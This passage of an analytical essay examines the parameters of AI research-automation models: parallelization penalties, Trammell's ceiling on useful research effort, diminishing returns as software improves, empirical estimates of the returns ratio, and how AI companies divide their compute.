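Papers also differ in what they raise to the power λ. The AI Futures Model applies it to coding labor, before bringing in experiment compute, which has an exponent of its own (ζ). In Jones's model and many later ones, λ applies to all research effort. Suppose labor and compute matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, and λ = 0.5. The two versions are:

Penalty on labor: (L^0.5)^0.5 · C^0.5 = L^0.25 · C^0.5

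Penalty on all research effort: (L^0.5 · C^0.5)^0.5 = L^0.25 · C^0.25

A company that hires ten times as many researchers without buying any chips gets 1.8 times the output in both versions. If it also buys ten times the compute, it gets 5.6 times the output in the first version and 3.2 times in the second. Studying companies that only hire more people would therefore not show which version is right. The difference also means that a modeler cannot simply copy a value of λ from one type of model into the other.

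Trammell's point about blueprints supports some penalty on compute as well, since two teams with their own chips can run the same experiment twice. A test by SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs on many chips, gives a rough idea of its size. One AI agent with 16 chips improved a small model's training program in about 8 hours. SkyPilot estimated that running the experiments one at a time would have taken about 72 hours. A ninefold speedup from 16 times the chips implies an exponent of 0.79. This is a single project with a simulated baseline, and it used only one agent, so it doesn't measure the penalty on labor.

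### Whether AI copies pay the same penalty

The values of λ in these models mostly reflect ideas about human teams. Kwa suggested that AI coders might coordinate better than people, especially with help from all the human coders they had replaced. In reply, Lifland agreed that AI and human labor should ideally have different penalties.

A new human researcher needs years of education and then time to learn how a company works, whereas a new copy of an AI system can start with everything an existing copy knows. Copies can also share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell thinks replacing people with AI could therefore cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together.

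Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If n agents each estimate whether an idea will work, and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, their average is as accurate as that of n/(1 + 0.1(n − 1)) independent agents. A hundred agents are then as accurate as 9.2 independent ones, and no number of agents can be more accurate than ten independent ones. The formula applies to pooling judgments, not to dividing up coding work, so shared errors should harm research taste more than coding. Trammell says AI teams are much less varied than human ones today, but expects that companies will eventually be able to train them to be more varied.

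Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports an early analysis of real swarms by the philosopher Toby Ord. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time, which corresponds to λ = 0.5. Ord also found that using ten times as many agents was as useful as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. This puts λ between 0.48 and 0.70, close to the range that modelers use for people. Ord had hoped for a lower value because it would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

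Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is more skeptical. He agrees that swarms solve many problems faster, but argues that they do much less to help AI solve harder problems, and that this gain may stop beyond some number of agents. He notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If taken as a measure of λ, these figures would give a value of just 0.1.

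It is a poor measure of λ, however, because some of the extra tokens may have gone into longer reasoning by individual agents, and a shortage of chips may have limited the number of experiments. Naam's distinction between speed and difficulty is more important. L^λ describes speed, for which Ord's figures support a λ of 0.5 or more. If further progress depends on ideas that no single agent could find, a λ measured on easier problems will be too high. Many people credit a large swarm with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a very hard result, but without a comparison to a smaller swarm, we can't tell how much the number of agents helped.

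### Trammell's ceiling

All of these estimates assume that λ stays the same however large the workforce gets. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that it cannot stay the same.

He starts by noting that with a constant exponent, each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same factor, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Ten minutes is 1/52,560 of a year, so at λ = 0.5 a company could make a year's progress in ten minutes if it had 52,560², or about 2.8 billion, times as many researchers. This would have no practical importance with human researchers, but some accounts of an intelligence explosion involve billions of AI agents.

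Trammell considers this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. AI research has similar delays because training runs include calculations that depend on earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but making each experiment finish sooner requires better technology, such as faster chips.

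A company also could not avoid the delays by trying everything at once. Even if each parameter were a single bit, storing every possible version of a 10-trillion-parameter model would take a device so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

He concludes that there is a limit to how much research effort can be useful at any given moment. Better tools, which he calls "parallelization technology", can raise this limit. For example, an accurate simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once, and Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents lets one project use more compute.

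Trammell develops the idea formally in a paper called *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. Its central assumption is that effective research effort equals either the effort available, R, or the effort that parallelization technology can absorb, P, whichever is smaller. Put into the law of motion, this gives:

dS/dt = min(R, P)^λ · S^(1−β)

While R is smaller than P, the ceiling has no effect. Trammell thinks this has usually been the case, which would explain why economists could leave P out. Once AI does all the research, R can grow much faster, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

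In the simplest version, R rises in proportion to S. To see what the ceiling does, suppose P rises in proportion to S^p. When P is smaller than R, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to S^(pλ−β). The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, values chosen so that, without a ceiling, software would improve explosively.

| How fast P rises | p | Effect of a tenfold rise in S on its growth rate |
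|---|---|---|
| As fast as R | 1 | 1.58 times as high |
| More slowly than R | 0.8 | 1.20 times as high |
| Just fast enough for steady growth | 0.67 | No change |
| More slowly still | 0.5 | 0.79 times as high |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. If parallelization technology keeps up with research effort, the usual explosion follows. If it lags a little, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it lags further, automating research may speed up progress a lot, but progress then continues at a steady exponential rate. The threshold between an explosion and steady exponential progress is p = β/λ. The stronger the feedback from better software to more research, the less parallelization technology has to keep up for an explosion to happen.

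The ceiling weakens a common argument for an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from empirical evidence that automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns. The usual test is whether software has improved faster than research inputs have grown. In Trammell's model, software must still pass this test for an explosion to occur with a fixed supply of chips, but passing is no longer enough to predict one.

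In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. The simulation reached a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not prevent this if task automation advanced quickly enough. Trammell's ceiling is a different kind of bottleneck because it can remain after AI has automated every task.

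Two other papers reach related conclusions with different arguments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI researchers might first take on the work that is easiest to divide, so the penalty would grow with each researcher added. In effect, λ would fall gradually, with no need for a fixed ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers a minimum time for producing each new generation of AI. Growth would keep accelerating as generations got shorter, then settle into a very fast exponential as they approached the minimum. This is much like Trammell's third case.

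### Replies to the argument

The ceiling applies only to gains from adding researchers, and Trammell does not claim that it will prevent or even delay an explosion. AI could speed up research in other ways. For instance, each copy could develop better research taste, and copies would not leave to start rival companies. The ceiling also does not rule out another kind of explosive economic growth, in which robots build more robots without needing new ideas.

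Agents could also become much easier to coordinate. If they had better memories and could exchange their internal states directly instead of writing to each other, they might avoid most duplicated work. But their experiments would still take just as long, so this would remove only part of the penalty.

The argument probably matters more for what happens after full automation than for when it arrives. Before the Automated Coder, AI in these models multiplies the useful work of human coders by modest factors, and a constant λ may be accurate enough over that range. Afterward, the number of AI researchers could rise a thousandfold or more, far outside the range of any data supporting the exponent. But if Naam is right that adding agents to a swarm already stops helping on hard problems, the ceiling could also affect when full automation arrives.

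### Testing it with teams of agents

Trammell proposes giving progressively larger teams of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as efficiently as possible. Keeping the time fixed helps separate the penalty for working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Researchers could find the team size at which extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size changes.

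His paper also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If each one works without the others, different teams could have found them all at the same time, but if many work only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order. This method needs no swarms, and it could show whether the long chains in Chai's two searches were necessary.

Several recent projects resemble the first experiment but measure other things. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The better agent's method reached the target in 2,930 training steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human method. That 2% gain shows how the agents compare with people, but not how a large team compares with a small one.

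METR (2026) used the same contest to propose an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than AI. It estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. A budget can pay for more agents, longer work by one agent or more experiments, so results by budget do not give a value for λ either. Ord's comparison is closer to what Trammell means because it varies the number of agents.

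*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) also provides some evidence on how quickly parallelization technology can improve. It compares an older and a newer swarm at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Both built a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. The newer swarm had better coordination, including a version-control system designed for agents, and produced work of similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Cursor had begun its swarm experiments earlier the same year, so at least some of this technology is improving quickly. But people had already designed SQLite, and building it is much easier to divide among agents than searching for a better training method.

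## Diminishing returns as software improves

Even a perfectly coordinated research team would slow down if it never grew, because it would use up the easiest improvements first. The difficulty exponent, β, measures how quickly this happens. Software efficiency (S) grows at the rate R / S^β, where R is research effort, so a company that has made its software ten times as efficient needs 10^β times as much research effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. That is twice the effort at β = 0.3, 3.2 times at β = 0.5 and ten times at β = 1. Kwa, in a simpler model for METR, treats any β from 0.3 to 1 as plausible.

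### Three kinds of difficulty

β is easy to confuse with the parallel exponent, λ. Suppose a company goes from 100 researchers to 200 overnight. How much faster the team works the next morning depends on λ but not yet on β, because the company's methods haven't changed. A year later, β matters a great deal because the larger team has used up more of the easy improvements. If half the researchers then left, the crowding would end immediately, but those improvements would remain used up.

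The AI Futures Model has a similar-sounding parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, which describes whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less progress than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes a tenfold increase in effective compute, and each doubling after that takes 10% less on a logarithmic scale. All the remaining doublings together then take ten tenfold increases, after which the horizon is infinite. This parameter describes how capability turns into longer tasks, while β describes how much research it takes to increase capability through software, so software could get harder to improve even as horizon doublings get easier.

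Lifland and colleagues report strong disagreement about whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, which is one reason they looked for other ways to forecast the Automated Coder. Kwa avoids the question by leaving time horizons out of his model, but he still needs a value for β.

### Balanced growth

Software efficiency grows at a steady rate when research effort rises as fast as S^β, so the steady rate is:

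growth rate of S = growth rate of R / β

Economists call this balanced growth. A quick check uses values near the middle of Kwa's ranges, with labor raised to a power of about 0.2 and compute to about 0.7. Labor doubles each year, a continuous growth rate of ln 2, or 0.69, and compute grows 2.6x a year, a rate of 0.96. Research effort then grows at 0.2 × 0.69 + 0.7 × 0.96 = 0.81, or about 2.2x a year. Dividing by β = 0.5 gives 1.6, so software efficiency grows about 5x a year, the rate Kwa assumes for the start of 2026.

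More than four fifths of the growth in effort comes from compute. The check leaves out any labor that AI adds. Its β of 0.5 is a little below the middle of Kwa's range. With the same inputs, balanced growth would be 15x a year at β = 0.3, 3.5x at β = 0.65 and 2.2x at β = 1.

Kwa starts every simulation with growth of 5x a year, regardless of β. Growth then drifts toward its balanced rate, falling if β is high and rising if β is low. Near that rate, the remaining gap shrinks at the same rate that research effort grows, so with these inputs it halves about every ten months. β therefore hardly affects a forecast for next year but has a large effect on one for 2032. Kwa found that β and the speed of automation were the two parameters that could delay his forecast most.

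Kwa assumes that from 2030 human labor grows 10% a year and compute doubles annually, with compute growth slowing to 1.25x a year by 2058. Under the same formula, balanced software growth at β = 0.5 would drop to 2.7x a year without help from AI, and eventually to 1.4x.

### Doubling research effort for good

Suppose a company doubles its research effort permanently, on top of the growth it had already planned. One might expect software to improve twice as fast from then on. It does so only at first. The law of motion can be rewritten to show why:

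d(S^β)/dt = β · R

So S^β is, apart from a constant, a running total of all the research effort so far. When effort doubles, the total gradually approaches twice what it would have been, as the new effort outweighs the old. Software efficiency ends up higher by a factor of 2^(1/β) and returns to its old growth rate. The table assumes software was growing 5x a year before the change.

| β | Lead in S after one year | Eventual lead in S | Eventual lead in time |
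|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5x | No limit | No limit |
| 0.3 | 2.9x | 10x | 1.4 years |
| 0.5 | 2.4x | 4x | 0.9 years |
| 1 | 1.8x | 2x | 0.4 years |

If the company doubles its research effort today and β = 0.5, software efficiency grows 12x in the first year instead of 5x, then 6.7x in the second year and 5.6x in the third. After that the growth rate is hard to distinguish from the old one, but the company stays almost a year ahead of its old path. That lead equals the time research effort would have taken to double anyway, because the company is now one doubling ahead on its old schedule.

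At β = 0, improvements don't get harder to find, and the growth rate doubles permanently. The AI 2027 timelines model implicitly assumed this, because it multiplied the pace of progress by the speed-up from AI without allowing for the easy improvements that faster progress would use up. The AI Futures Project says its newer model forecasts full coding automation about three to five years later, mostly because it models the automation of research better.

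Software efficiency will keep growing faster than before only if AI assistance keeps increasing. If AI doubled research effort every year, on top of existing growth, then at β = 0.5 software efficiency would eventually grow 20x a year instead of 5x. A forecaster who observes a 2x uplift therefore also needs to know how fast the uplift is rising.

### When better software speeds up its own improvement

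Many papers combine λ and β into the returns ratio, r = λ/β, with λ applied to all research effort. This ratio is the percentage gain in software efficiency that a company eventually gets from 1% more effort. At r = 2, doubling effort eventually makes software four times as efficient. At r = 0.5, it takes four times the effort to make software twice as efficient. In the table above, R already includes any loss from crowding, so λ is 1 and r is 1/β.

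The ratio becomes more important once AI does all the research. Suppose that labor is the only input and the number of chips is fixed, so that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to S. Without Trammell's ceiling, and apart from a constant, the law of motion then becomes:

growth rate of S = S^λ / S^β = S^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement adds more research than the next improvement requires. Growth accelerates as software improves, and in the equation S reaches infinity at a finite date. If r is below 1, the extra researchers do not offset the rising difficulty, and growth slows. With compute as a second input, accelerating growth requires a higher r, and an r above 1 may not be enough if labor and compute are poor substitutes.

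Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, shows how much the feedback depends on r, which here counts only the return to labor, with compute held fixed. At their median r of 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency initially takes about 3% less time than the last. At the top of their range, 3.6, it takes 14% less time, and at the bottom, 0.4, it takes 37% more. They also assume that r falls as software approaches its limit. In their median case, progress accelerates at first, then starts to slow after training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

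Economists would classify software progress with r below 1 as a fizzle, but it can still be fast enough to look like an explosion for most practical purposes. Davidson and Houlden assume that software recently doubled in efficiency every three months, and that full automation makes this eight times faster at first. If r then stays at 0.6 and software is not close to any ultimate limit, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Software still doubles 15 times in about 18 months before returning to its old pace, which makes it more than 30,000 times as efficient.

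The explosive case can't occur within the parameter ranges Kwa uses in his model. As automation nears 100%, the productivity of the people doing the remaining tasks rises in proportion to effective compute raised to the power v, where v is the speed of automation. With compute fixed, growth accelerates only if v times the labor exponent is greater than β, but in Kwa's ranges that product is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3. In most of his simulations, software still becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, because compute keeps growing and automation keeps adding labor.

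In the AI Futures Model, improving research taste can make software growth explosive. If taste rises in proportion to S^m, where S is software efficiency, and the number of experiments is fixed, then the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β). A "taste-only singularity" therefore requires m > β, which means that research taste must double faster than the difficulty of further progress.

At β = 0.5, a tenfold gain in software efficiency (S) makes further progress 3.2 times as hard. In the model, one standard deviation of skill among human researchers multiplies research taste by about 1.5, so AI's taste would have to improve by about 2.7 standard deviations with every tenfold gain in S to offset the added difficulty. That is most of the distance from a median researcher to the best in a thousand. At β = 0.3 it would need only 1.6 standard deviations, and at β = 1 it would need 5.4. Whether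 a taste-only singularity happens depends as much on β as on how fast AI's taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn measured a three-month doubling time for AI's research taste, which made such a singularity look much more likely.

### Estimates from other software

Most estimates of r come from fields where researchers can compare the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, takes the Stockfish developers' estimates of how much each update improved playing strength and converts them into equivalent increases in computing time. It measures research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes, and estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If r is 0.83, Stockfish's developers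 need about 2.3 times the cumulative effort to double its efficiency, but the data are also compatible with r slightly above 1.

The tests are experiments, and their number depends on available computers as well as developers. So 0.83 is probably closer to a return on all research effort than to a return on labor alone. The figure is therefore less optimistic than it first appears for an AI company with a fixed supply of chips.

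For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the median estimates were all above 1, but none by a statistically significant margin. In each field, Epoch AI had only one average growth rate for software efficiency, and it measured effort by the number of authors publishing relevant papers. Researchers cannot test whether the law of motion fits with a single data point, so Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho put more weight on Stockfish.

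Returns for the whole economy are far lower. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) put r at about 0.32 for the United States, and Epoch's replication gave 0.25. At 0.25, doubling productivity takes 16 times the research effort. Software seems to be an unusually rewarding field for research, although it might become more like other fields as it matures.

Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch's computer vision estimate of 1.4 and adjusted it for an AI company that has automated its research but cannot get more chips.

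| Reason for the adjustment | Change | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable AI researchers | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompting | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No new, larger scale of hardware to find methods for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
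| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments almost triple the starting value and the downward ones more than reverse the increase, so errors in any one step matter. The factor of 2, for example, is a compromise between 1.7, from toy machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Davidson and Houlden allow r to be three times higher or lower than 1.2 and give equal weight to equal ratios within that range. This implies a 58% chance that r is above 1, so their headline probability of about 60% that progress will accelerate comes directly from the range they chose.

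The adjustment for experiment compute looks too small to merit much confidence. Elsewhere in the paper, Davidson and Houlden assume that labor accounts for half of software progress. Halving r at that step, with the other adjustments unchanged, would give a final value of about 0.8. They defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies can't run many more of these experiments than before because the runs have grown along with the supply of chips. If so, growing compute contributed less to past progress than its share suggests, and losing that growth would slow progress less.

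### Ho and Whitfill's calculation

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimated r more directly from OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They assumed that software had been improving at a steady rate, so that r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. In continuous terms, OpenAI's compute grew at a rate of 1.3 a year (3.7x), its staff at 0.85 (2.3x) and software efficiency at 1.1 (3x). They gave compute a weight of 0.67 and labor the remaining 0.33, based on how AI companies divide their spending. The result is:

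r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

This return assumes that labor and compute grow together. If AI multiplies the labor while the number of chips stays fixed, a Cobb-Douglas function with a labor share of one third cuts the return threefold, to about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r for language models from the number of published papers. Their central estimate was above 1, but dividing by three puts all their estimates below 1.

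The result is fairly robust to faster software progress than assumed. At 10x a year, r would be 2 and the return to labor 0.67. The return would reach 1 only if software efficiency grew more than 30x a year with the same inputs. The weight on labor matters more, because it determines how much r is cut when compute is fixed. That cut also accounts for most of the difference between this calculation and Davidson and Houlden's. If they had divided r by three for fixed compute, instead of reducing it by a quarter, their final value would have been about 0.5.

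Another difference is what counts as better software. Ho and Whitfill measure savings in training compute. Davidson and Houlden try to measure how much more research the AI systems can do, which is closer to what the feedback loop requires. They estimate that each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of AI researchers, which would raise Ho and Whitfill's 0.32 to 0.64. Multiplying by the factor of 1.45 for later improvements brings it to 0.93, just below 1. Epoch similarly warns that r = 1 is not always a meaningful threshold, because its computer vision data describe training efficiency and its reinforcement learning data describe how much experience a system needs.

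### Weaknesses in the data

Researchers infer software efficiency by comparing models trained at different times and with different amounts of compute, and attributing to software the improvement that compute can't explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. It also notes that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. If the estimated growth rate of S is off by some percentage, r is off by the same percentage.

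Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, which further complicates estimates of r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A researcher who compares an old small run with a new large one would count the full factor of 4 as software progress, though part of it came from having more chips. That part would disappear if the supply of chips stopped growing, so the estimate of r would be too high. Davidson thinks the error is small for AI companies' own figures, because they probably measure progress every few months, and their runs don't grow much in that time. The problem is worse for estimates based on published models, and Davidson and Houlden made a cut of almost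 half in their 2025 estimate to correct for it.

Effort is hard to measure too, because companies use ideas developed elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a design feature that language models inherited from computer vision. Counting papers on language or OpenAI's staff would miss that work. Academia's research staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. But outside ideas may be less useful to leading companies because nobody has tested them in large training runs.

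A further weakness is the assumption of steady growth. Efficiency that grows 3x a year for two years and 9x a year for the next two has an average growth rate of 5.2x a year, which describes neither period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that capabilities sped up on three of four measures around when reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on unusual programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change. If growth has recently sped up, the assumption poorly describes the years that supply most of the data. Some estimates also give λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic, and hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either exponent alone.

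### A break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which could in principle show β changing (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

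If software now improves much faster for the same effort, research has become easier than modelers thought, but if effort has risen, β may be unchanged. Loss data alone cannot distinguish these cases, because loss depends on the effective compute of pretraining, which a company can increase with more chips as well as better methods.

The change is also too large to treat as a normal speed-up. Under the usual scaling laws, loss approaches a floor, and each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers it by less than the last. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute would therefore have to grow at least seven times as fast. If effective compute was growing 13x a year before the change, as Kwa assumes, it would now be growing more than 60-million-fold a year. It is much more likely that OpenAI's pretraining had been improving unusually slowly before February.

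In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though almost three years separate them. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years by means other than lowering loss. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A forecaster who used loss to measure S would have concluded that software had hardly improved between the two models.

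gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs neither a burst of AI labor nor a lower β. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have applied the accumulated improvements together and used chips that it had been unable to put to good use earlier. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 would have left enough time for another large training run.

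On this account, researchers had been making progress all along, but this progress appeared late in the loss data because a published model reflects only what the company has managed to put into a training run. The law of motion describes what researchers know how to do. Averaging the two periods gives a fall of roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate, which is still some acceleration but far less than sevenfold.

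There are also reasons to doubt the size of the break. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The test set is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the mismatch.

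### More effort or easier progress

METR's assessment of Anthropic is more useful here, because it estimates both the speed-up and its cause. Davidson points out that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must revise their view of the feedback loop, because either AI has added more to research effort than expected or the same effort now produces more progress. Someone who doubts that AI has helped much should therefore conclude that progress has become easier, which also makes an intelligence explosion more likely.

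If METR's estimates are right, easier progress can explain only a little of the speed-up. Of the roughly twofold speed-up, Lifland and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.7 to AI, which leaves a factor of about 1.2. If AI instead contributed nothing, Cotra's calculation implies that software efficiency would have to grow 2.6 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. If none of this faster growth came from more effort, β would have to be 2.6 times lower, and Ho and Whitfill's return to labor would rise from 0.32 to about 0.8. Even under these extreme assumptions, the return would stay below 1, at least on their measure of software.

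The blogger nostalgebraist, one such skeptic, argues in a late-2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress at OpenAI and Anthropic sped up only once each, by a factor of about two. OpenAI's speedup came in 2024 with its first reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's came in late 2025, perhaps because it started large-scale training of reasoning models later. If AI assistance had caused a second speedup across the industry, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

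In the law of motion, a new training method that makes all research more productive has the same effect as a permanent increase in effort. It raises the growth rate at first, but half of that increase is gone in roughly a year or less at current input growth. Nostalgebraist finds, however, that OpenAI's progress stayed at its new rate after 2024. A single discovery cannot fully explain this unless β is close to zero. OpenAI may have kept increasing the compute it spent on reinforcement learning, which would leave β unchanged. Or the new method may have opened up improvements that have not yet become harder to find, which would lower β for as long as they lasted.

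Outsiders could separate these possibilities if AI companies published the training compute used for each model, split between pretraining and reinforcement learning, along with their own regular measurements of software efficiency. Davidson has asked companies for data on how much compute their methods save at different scales. Companies now publish capability scores and, since November, some pretraining losses, but both reflect the combined effects of better software and more compute.

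## Experiment compute as an input

An AI company can use the same chips to train its next model, test research ideas, run AI coders or serve customers. To include experiment compute in the law of motion, a modeler needs to know how much of the total compute goes to testing ideas and how much research speeds up when that amount grows.

### How companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. The final training runs of the models it released, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million. The other $4.5 billion of R&D spending was two thirds of OpenAI's total compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, explain that such money buys experiments at various scales, synthetic training data,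 tests of ideas before a large run, and models that the company never releases.

The figures are rough. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the end of that year. OpenAI also spread its research costs over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two. Final runs would be 8% of R&D compute if OpenAI had spread the costs over three years and 12% if it had not spread them at all, but the conclusion is the same in both cases.

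Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. Final training runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. A company that can copy what works from the leaders should need fewer experiments, which would explain MiniMax's higher share but not Z.ai's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on the Hailuo models, whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess. Without Hailuo, the share falls to about 12%.

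Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because chips often sit idle during experiments while researchers fix failed jobs. If experiments use chips half as efficiently as final runs, OpenAI's final runs made up about 18% of its R&D computation.

Spending has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, based on a projection. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. These figures suggest that R&D accounted for a little over half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, down from almost three quarters in 2024.

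AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects how a leading company would divide its compute once AI does much of the research. Experiments would get 35%, compared with only 5% to 10% for running the AI researchers themselves. Synthetic data would get 20%, and the rest would go to training runs and outside users.

### The compute exponent

In the AI Futures Model, experiment compute has an exponent, ζ, of 0.65 by default. Doubling the compute therefore multiplies its contribution by 1.57, and increasing it tenfold multiplies the contribution by 4.5. One reason to expect diminishing returns is that a company with few chips tests its most promising ideas first, so extra chips go to worse ones. Another is that researchers can't use the results of one experiment to design others that run at the same time. SkyPilot's test with 16 chips implied a somewhat higher exponent, 0.79, but on a far smaller project.

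If a company increases both its coders and its experiment compute tenfold, the coders contribute 3.2 times as much as before (at λ = 0.5) and the compute contributes 4.5 times as much. Experiment throughput rises by a factor between the two, even though the ratio of coders to compute hasn't changed.

Kwa's model has a similar-looking exponent on compute, about 0.7 near the middle of his ranges. Like his labor exponent, it already includes the input's relative importance, which the AI Futures Model sets separately. Ten times the compute with the same labor increases research effort fivefold in Kwa's model, but only roughly doubles throughput in the AI Futures Model if labor and compute have equal weight there.

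Neither exponent distinguishes between running more experiments and running larger ones. Some economists count only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, and a company may not be able to run more of those if its training runs grow as fast as its supply of chips.

### Fixed shares

The AI Futures Model gives training, experiments and AI coders fixed percentages of the company's compute. In the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one commenter asked why it didn't assume that companies divide their compute optimally, so that the modelers wouldn't have to guess how companies behave. Halstead replied that the modelers had not had time to look into this and had expected it to affect the results less than other things.

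Halstead had also found it hard to decide what "optimal" should mean. A company that wants the best possible model at the end of the year should spend all its compute on experiments at first, then switch all of it to training on a certain date. He thought it unnatural to build a timeline model around deadlines like this. A training run also uses the methods available when it starts, so its value depends on how many experiments the company ran earlier.

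Halstead proposed a simple test of whether a company divides its chips optimally between AI coders and experiments. If it does, it can lose one chip from its coders and maintain its pace of research by adding exactly one to its experiments. He bet that his own model would fail the test.

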